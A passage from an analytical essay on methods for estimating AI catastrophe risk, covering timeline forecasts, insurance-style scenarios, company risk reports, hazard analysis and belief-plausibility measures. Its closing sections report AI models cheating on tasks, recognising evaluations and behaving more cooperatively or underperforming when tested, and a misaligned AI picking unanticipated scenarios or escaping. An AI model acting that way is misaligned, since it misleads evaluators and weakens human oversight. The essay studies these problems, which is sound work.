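The rows are not strictly comparable because their milestones differ. The change in April 2026 came partly from new data and partly from judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon required for full automation from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

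By August the group had doubts about using time horizons at all. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is closer to the quantity the model needs, although company staff often have to estimate it themselves.

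### A result that almost no run had predicted

The biggest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which saw internal company data for the assessment, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

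In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

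The group then kept only the simulation runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for AI that can replace all human researchers was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Ozone modellers used the same kind of screening when they discarded runs that disagreed with instrument measurements of gases, but they kept 125 of 329 runs. The AI group kept only a small minority of its runs, based on an estimate that was partly a guess, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If nearly every run disagrees with the estimate of the present, either the estimate is wrong or the model probably has a structural error. Lifland and his co-authors looked for such an error but reached no strong conclusions.

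### The forecasts against 2026 data

AI 2027's calculations can be checked, which is an advantage over most accounts of AI catastrophe. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to roughly 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they still reported slower measurable progress than they had predicted.

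Forecasters more often underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little, while AI 2027 had predicted modestly faster progress than occurred.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

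The growth rate seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might bias the trend.

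Each doubling in the time a task takes people also need not make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Part of an apparent acceleration could come from AI systems passing through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

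Measurements near the limit of a test are especially uncertain. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

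The larger dispute is whether success on test tasks carries over to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on benchmarks in September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (roughly 9 minutes).

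The gap is much smaller at lower reliability. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably a few hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Naam's comparison is limited because it includes no comparable data from Anthropic and because some of the tasks that staff gave to agents may have been impossible. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's explanation of its own method, also warns that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

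Research also requires judgment. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI was behind the scenario on the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, but by the group's reading of METR's assessment, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of it. A model that calculates the speed-up from benchmark scores cannot easily produce both results. Although the trend in task length is fairly well established, the forecast also depends on the connection between task length and the speed of research, which is not well established.

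### GATE, a model that connects AI to the economy

The research institute Epoch AI took a different approach in GATE, which it released in 2025. GATE does combine several mechanisms in one set of equations:

1. Investors spend money on computer chips and on research that makes AI software more efficient.
2. This spending increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.
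3. More effective compute allows AI to automate a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
4. Automation raises economic output, which leaves more money to invest.

The third and fourth steps handle dependence between tasks. Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI automates 90% of them at almost no cost. If all workers move to the remaining 10%, those tasks get ten times as much labour, and output can rise at most tenfold. The tasks AI cannot do limit growth, however good AI becomes at the others.

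GATE's outputs include investment, wages and economic growth, which economists already measure. But one of its main inputs, the computing power needed for full automation, is unknown, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. The standard version also assumes that investors foresee the results of their spending, though real investors do not.

Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. Climate models of this type usually contain a damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into economic loss. GATE has no equivalent for loss of control, so no choice of inputs can make it predict a catastrophe. GATE already has equations for combining mechanisms, but to add a damage function for loss of control, a modeller would need to know how the chance of losing control changes as AI takes over more tasks, and researchers have not been able to measure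 this.

### Scenarios with losses and probabilities attached

If nobody can calculate the harm, analysts could describe many possible harms and estimate each one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for this based on terrorism insurance. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m.

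Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, listing the people and AI systems involved, their actions and the order of events.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for types of disaster that have already happened.
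4. The agency combines all the estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

The average yearly loss is the sum, over all types of event, of frequency times average damage:

expected loss = Σ λ × ξ

Here λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average damage per event. If past AI accidents happen once every ten years and cost $2 billion each, the expected damage is $0.2 billion a year. The underwriters also consider two imagined disasters, a 1-in-100-year event that would cost $50 billion and a 1-in-1,000-year event that would cost $400 billion. These add $0.5 billion and $0.4 billion a year, for a total of $1.1 billion. An estimate based only on past accidents would miss more than four-fifths of that total.

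The design sensibly separates the writers from the underwriters. A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and underwriters who did not write it are freer to give it a very low probability. For AI 2027, by contrast, members of the same team both wrote the story and made the forecasts.

The proposal includes a proof that analysts who do not speculate underestimate the risk. But the proof measures their error against the speculators' total. It assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. If underwriters consistently exaggerate, each new story makes the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this possibility and rely on the underwriters' scepticism to limit the exaggeration.

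The model also treats disasters as independent, which matters more for the chance of extreme losses than for the average loss. Suppose two disasters each have a 1% chance per year and would each cost $100 billion. The average loss is $2 billion a year whether or not they are related. But the chance of losing $200 billion in a single year is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1 in 100 if they always occur together. Governments and insurers worry most about such years. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a failure in one sector, such as electricity, could spread to others.

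### Whether speculation reaches the unimagined

Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have happened, those someone has imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Each new story moves an event from the third group to the second. This reduces the problem that Lewis's committee found in the Reactor Safety Study, whose trees contained only the failures their makers had thought of.

The total covers only the first two groups, so the problem remains. The procedure does not measure the risk in the third group, which Carpenter and colleagues treat as given from outside. They also warn that analysts who have worked through many stories may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk. If independent teams kept producing the same stories, that would be some evidence that few remained, but teams with similar training could miss the same ones.

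Unlike an accidental failure, a misaligned AI system that knew which scenarios people had prepared for could choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, although secrecy would make it harder for others to check and improve them.

### What detail adds and what it costs

A detailed scenario is useful even if its probability is unknown. Writing one tests its coherence, because the writer has to explain how each event leads to the next. For example, it is hard to describe an AI system escaping without deciding where it would find enough computers to run on. If the writer can't answer such questions, the scenario may be impossible. Answering them shows only that the writer found no contradiction.

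AI 2027 is also useful for thinking about timing. If AI research accelerated as in the worked example, a stage that would take people four years would take five months, so a law that took a year to pass would come too late. This would be true whatever Agent-4's goals were.

Scenarios can also identify early signs. Faster research inside companies is a central step in AI 2027, so METR's assessment was immediately relevant to the scenario. Such measurements can show whether the world is moving towards the scenario's early stages. They are much less informative about the ending, which depends on politics and on the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds this pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical predictions held up and most of the political ones did not.

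Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more likely, and usually makes it less likely. This follows from the chain rule of probability. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. With 20 such steps, it is about 1%. The same rule applies to Carlsmith's six premises, but a month-by-month story contains far more than six claims.

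People often judge an outcome more likely when it comes with a story about its causes, because the story makes it seem more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. An invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone, but the average estimates were 0.47% for the invasion and break together and 0.14% for the break alone.

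A low probability for the exact scenario in AI 2027 therefore doesn't imply a low probability of AI catastrophe. China could steal a model in a different month, for example, without changing the outcome. To estimate the risk, an analyst would have to add up the probabilities of all versions of the scenario that lead to the same harm, whatever their incidental details.

The Atlanta exercise avoids this difficulty because insurers estimate only their losses. Specifying the street corner and wind direction makes the damage easier to calculate, and nobody has to estimate how likely that particular bomb is. Carpenter and colleagues ask underwriters for a frequency as well. Details that specific make the frequency almost zero, unless the underwriters treat the story as an example of a wider class of events. They would then have to decide how wide that class is and avoid counting the same disasters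 under more than one story.

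## Risk judgments made without a calculated probability

AI companies have to decide how to use their models before anyone can calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so some write an argument about the risk and end it with a rating such as "low". In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Fabien Roger, one of the report's four authors, has since criticised SaferAI's detailed models of cyberattacks.

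Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the period up to 15 July and assesses the risks from automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model the company calls Model 2.

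### From eight claims to one word

A model is misaligned if it has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's argument about this danger has eight main claims, which draw on four kinds of evidence:

- Capability tests help show whether a model could do serious harm without anyone noticing. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined how well Claude Mythos Preview could reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.
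- Behavioural evidence comes from an alignment assessment of the new models and from experience with earlier ones. Anthropic also considers how it trained the new models and what it has learned from deliberately adversarial training.
- Safeguards include monitoring of the models' work inside the company, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments.
- Deployment conditions affect how much harm a model could do. Anthropic separates internal from external use, and harm that people can reverse from harm they cannot.

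The table sets out how six of the claims fit together.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered | Low risk | No separate claim |

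The other two claims apply to every row. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the other is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

The argument has the same structure as the chain rule, but uses words instead of numbers. Anthropic relies heavily on safeguards for the first two rows. It has less confidence in them for the third, so its argument there depends more on its evidence that no such model exists. The resulting risk depends on which probabilities the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 75%, the chance of a pervasively misaligned model whose harm nobody prevents is at most 0.25% (0.01 × 0.25). If they mean 5% and 60%, it is at most 2% (0.05 × 0.40), eight times as much.

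Anthropic supports its judgment of "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which supports a weaker conclusion on its own. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each support "unlikely", and two arguments about training each support "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a flaw. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds, and each argument rests on evidence that is three times as likely from a safe model as from a misaligned one. If the four are independent, the odds of misalignment fall to 1 to 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), a probability of about 1.2%. The probability falls only to 25% if all four depend on the same assumption, because they then count as one argument.

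The most obvious assumption of this kind is about how often models recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). If they do so more often than Anthropic believes, its alignment assessment and its impression of earlier models become less reliable, and its capability tests may too. Anthropic lists this as one of four limitations that could make its rating wrong. The others are that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

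Improvements in capability can also weaken the argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That claim becomes harder to defend as models become more reliable, even if their behaviour is no worse.

### Why a safety case needs every claim

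A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic's reports resemble safety cases. Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot replace risk models, because a safety case does not aim to cover every route to harm or to estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases.

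High confidence in a safety case requires even higher confidence in each claim it depends on. If a case needs eight independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

If eight claims are independent, we need about 99.4% confidence in each to be 95% confident that all of them are true. If they are not independent and we are 95% confident in each, our confidence that all eight are true could be anywhere from 60%, when no two claims are ever false together, to 95%, when they are always true or false together.

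This applies only to claims that are necessary for the conclusion. The four arguments against pervasive misalignment support one another, so if one failed, the others could still hold. A system may be safe even if a necessary claim is false, but the argument would then have failed to show that it is safe.

Claims about safeguards can be wrong for mundane reasons. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Citing the August report, The Next Web says these classifiers were off for 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months, until April 2026. A test of how well the classifiers recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed that they were off.

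### METR's reviews

In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The model had saturated the relevant tests, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR found problems with the survey as well. METR's objection was to the argument, so it does not imply that the risk was high. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

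The dispute over the August report concerned how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

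In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from those models was low. People can agree on a rating as broad as "low" even when they disagree about one of its inputs, which makes the rating robust but also slow to change with new evidence.

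The number mattered more for the threshold than for the rating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions Anthropic's policy sets for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

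No available measurement could have distinguished 1.97 from 2, since METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The policy can still work under that much uncertainty because it refers to what the company expects and what is plausible, but this leaves the company to decide when its expectations are strong enough.

Outsiders can check little of this. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, for its companion assessment of the acceleration, METR interviewed staff and saw training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and Anthropic's own forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could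 not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might therefore interpret it differently, but they would need access to it first. Mowshowitz argues that Congress should ask to see the full report.

Access also varies between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers expected different terms for future reviews.

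### From unsafe commands to 250 loss scenarios

METR's reviews start from an argument a company has already made, whereas analysts using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, examine how people and machines control one another and how that control could break down. They treat an accident as a loss of control over a system, whether or not any part has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can create a hazard even when it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

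Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents. By loss of control they mean that people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, reverse or stop the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. Their analysis has four steps:

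1. They list the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. There are six losses, including loss of human control over the company's code, and eight hazards. One hazard is that the agent works faster than people can detect and stop a problem.
2. They draw the control structure. A safety team and software engineers give commands to the agent, the agent changes the code, and information flows back up.
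3. They take each of seven commands or actions and ask when it would be unsafe. It could be dangerous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. This produces 22 unsafe control actions.
4. They ask how each unsafe action, or a safe command that has no effect, could come about. The person or system in control might decide badly despite having correct information, or might have wrong or late information. The command might fail to get through, or it might arrive and not have the expected effect.

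The fourth step produced about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers reduced to about 30 general types (their published list has 35). A language model generated the scenarios, and a second copy of the model grouped them. The researchers warn that this method could have skewed the selection and does not guarantee a complete list.

In one of the 22 unsafe actions, the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. The study traces this to four types of scenario.

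| General type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Procedural delay | The team sees the problem, but the company's decision process takes too long |
| Missing or delayed feedback | The warning exists but does not reach the team in time |
| Too much noise | The warning is buried in routine data |
| Prior propagation | Other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output |

None of these requires a broken part, which analysts usually look for when they draw a fault tree. In the generic company, people review a flagged session about 30 minutes after the agent has finished. If another system uses the agent's code within five minutes, the shutdown command comes too late even if everyone follows the rules. Analysts can see this gap in the design without knowing how often the delay would matter. They can also see that the company could close it by slowing the agent down or holding back its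 output until the reviewers have caught up.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. They used the first to check whether published safety frameworks assign responsibility for each control. They found a named authority for expanding a model's deployment but none for restricting it, although companies may have one that they do not disclose. They used the second to look for ways that normal work can gradually weaken safeguards. The same company policies govern the engineers, the agent, the code reviews and the monitoring, so if staff relax those policies under pressure to work faster, all the safeguards weaken together. Relaxed policies are therefore a common cause of failure, like the tsunami at Fukushima, and the researchers identified them without estimating a correlation.

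The researchers deliberately gave no probabilities and did not rank the hazards. Like SaferAI's researchers, they had no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes to count. They also thought tests of models' tendencies were still too immature to provide reliable inputs. Estimating likelihoods would also require records of incidents, alerts and reviews that only the companies have, and they thought figures based on public documents would look more precise than they were.

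Their caution seems right, but it gives a company with time to fix only five of the 35 problems no way to choose among them. The list also depends on who draws the control structure, and the researchers accept that other analysts would identify different hazards. Barrett and colleagues add that their own STPA framework, which helps people control a system they have already decided to have, does not address alignment or whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems.

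### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes two measures, belief and plausibility, for expressing some of the missing information in numbers without pretending to know a probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one. The plausibility is 4/6, because four sides have or could have one. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance about the die, and imagining many rolls will not close it.

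Lohn records such a judgment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then:

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can both give a 25% chance of catastrophe while knowing very different amounts. One might have full information, with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, which makes the plausibility of catastrophe 25%. The other might have almost none, with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, which makes the plausibility 99.7%. More research would be much more useful to the second expert, but a reader who sees only the 25% figure cannot tell the two experts apart.

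Two groups can also hold the same belief while their probabilities differ greatly. In one survey, people concerned about AI gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100, while sceptics gave 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have a belief of 0.05% and disagree only about how much evidence there is against extinction. Nobody asked them the further questions that would show whether they do.

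A change in Anthropic's reports shows why the distinction is useful. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with less confidence because its tests had begun to saturate. When a test saturates, it stops providing evidence of safety without providing new evidence of danger. In an invented example, if C stays at 0.01 while N falls from 0.79 to 0.39, belief stays at 1% but plausibility rises from 21% to 61%, and the word "low" could describe the risk both before and after the change.

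Combining several experts' judgments is harder. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent, the combined judgment depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent and on how the analyst treats conflict between the experts.

| Meaning of the remainder | Treatment of conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | There is none | 32% | 100% |
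| Certainty of no catastrophe | Remove it and rescale (Dempster's rule) | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Count it as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32, since either expert's evidence is enough. In the other two rows, the weight on both experts supporting catastrophe is only 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and the weight on their conflict is (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29. Dempster's rule divides the 0.03 by the 0.71 left after removing the conflict, while Yager's rule adds the 0.29 to ignorance.

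So the same two opening numbers can produce a belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming for the rules to give such different results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Analysts also have more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating belief and plausibility. The strongest part of the proposal is probably Lohn's simplest suggestion, that when experts give a probability, policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

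### Decisions that need a comparison

Many decisions do not depend on the exact risk. A company should name someone who can restrict a model's deployment whether the chance of needing to is 1% or 10%, because doing so takes little effort. It should also turn on a filter it has already built. STPA is well suited to finding gaps like these, and a safety case helps reviewers expose unsupported claims, as METR did with the survey of 16 employees.

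Setting priorities is harder without a calculated probability. In August, Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment and automated research both "low", so a manager with money for one more safeguard cannot tell from the ratings which danger is greater. The change from "very low" to "low" shows that misalignment risk rose, but it could have doubled or grown tenfold.

Ratings also cannot be added together to give the total risk from successive models. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe for each new model, and the risks were independent, ten such models would carry a combined risk of almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Every "low" rating could be correct while the total risk became unacceptable. A regulator would need a probability for each model, or at least an upper limit, to notice this.

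The same problem arises when precautions are expensive. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth buying, on average, if the loss has more than a 1% chance of happening. If belief and plausibility are the lower and upper limits of that chance, the measure is worth buying in every row of the table for the two experts, though Lohn warns that they are not always such limits when evidence conflicts. For the expert with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, the calculation gives no answer, because 1% lies between the two. How much to spend then depends on how cautious the decision-maker wants to be about a danger that the evidence neither supports nor excludes.

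## What the attempts share and why none matches the ozone models

All five attempts to assess AI risk break a large question into smaller ones, and none has a measured link between AI systems' behavior and large-scale harm. The table compares these attempts and the two older cases against the six requirements drawn from the ozone models. The entries are judgments, and "partly" covers a wide range.

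| Case | Measurable state | Laws that hold outside the laboratory | Rule of combination | Stated outside inputs | Observable output | Present-day checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone models, 1985 | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reactor Safety Study | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Carlsmith's premises and networks | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cyberattack models | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
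| Loss-of-control score | Partly | Not shown | Partly | Yes | In simulations | In simulations |
| AI 2027 and its successor model | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | For AI progress only | For AI progress only |
| Company ratings and hazard analysis | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Among the AI cases, the cyberattack models come closest to the ozone models, because victims can count their losses. The largest gap is in the second column, where no AI case has component laws that researchers have shown to hold outside the test.

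### A rule of combination without a conservation law

The ozone models used the continuity equation to account for molecules. A molecule that leaves one layer of air has to arrive in another, so a wrong reaction rate for one gas usually produces a wrong amount of another gas, which instruments can detect. The chain rule of probability is as certain as the continuity equation, but it helps detect far fewer errors because an analyst can assign any number between 0 and 1 to each step without violating it.

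Reactor engineers had no conservation law for accidents either. They used logic to combine failures, which worked because they knew how the plant's parts connected. Researchers have not agreed on a structure for modeling AI risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other options, and warns that if two groups model the same danger with different structures, comparing their results is itself a problem.

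Some quantities in an AI deployment do have to add up, however. Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 code changes a day and its reviewers can check 2,000. The rest must either wait or go into use unchecked:

growth of the backlog = changes submitted − changes reviewed − changes released without review

If the company lets at most 20,000 changes wait for review, it reaches that limit in two and a half days. After that, it must slow the agents down or release 8,000 unchecked changes a day, whatever the agents' motives. A company could measure every term in this equation and calculate how much work escapes review, but a modeller would still need to know how much of that work is harmful.

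### Measurements that go out of date

A rate coefficient that chemists measured correctly in 1975 is still correct today, but measurements of AI systems can become outdated within days. In November 2026, a researcher who writes as peralice tested whether Anthropic's models cheat less on a task when the instructions say that the environment measures agents' behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that this notice reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%, but reduced cheating by its successor, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%. These results are tentative and come from one environment, but anyone who had concluded from Fable 5.1 that such a notice hardly matters would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

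The same thing has happened across a whole country's models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese systems went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US systems in a few months.

Changing the setting can affect a result as much as changing the model. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The simulations had two rival powers, as in the years around 1960, so the 95% figure does not show how a crisis among several powers would develop. It also does not show how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice.

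Earlier modellers had milder versions of this problem. Ozone modellers fitted their mixing coefficient to the present atmosphere and could not be sure it would still apply if the atmosphere changed. Rasmussen's team advised against using its reactor results for more than about five years.

The best reply is to forecast trends instead of fixed values. Any single measurement of how long a task AI can complete soon goes out of date, but the growth rate has held up when others recalculated it. This works for quantities that change smoothly, but the effect of peralice's added line jumped from 4 to 27 percentage points between one version and the next, which no trend in the earlier data would have predicted.

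### AI systems that recognise tests

AI evaluators have to deal with components that behave differently under inspection, a problem that ozone modellers and reactor engineers did not have. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

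An AI model that recognises a test can distort two inputs to a risk model. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that the AI may underperform on capability tests and act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026) expects the distortion to become harder to detect, because more capable AI models should be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

To correct for the distortion, an evaluator needs to know how often a model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of all tests, the measured rate is:

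0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

If it suspects 96% of them, the measured rate falls to about 2.3%. The model now looks more than twice as safe, although its rate in real use, where we assume it suspects nothing, is still 10%.

Companies publish more about how often models suspect a test than about how that suspicion changes their behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those of Opus 5, internal signals showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how far this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

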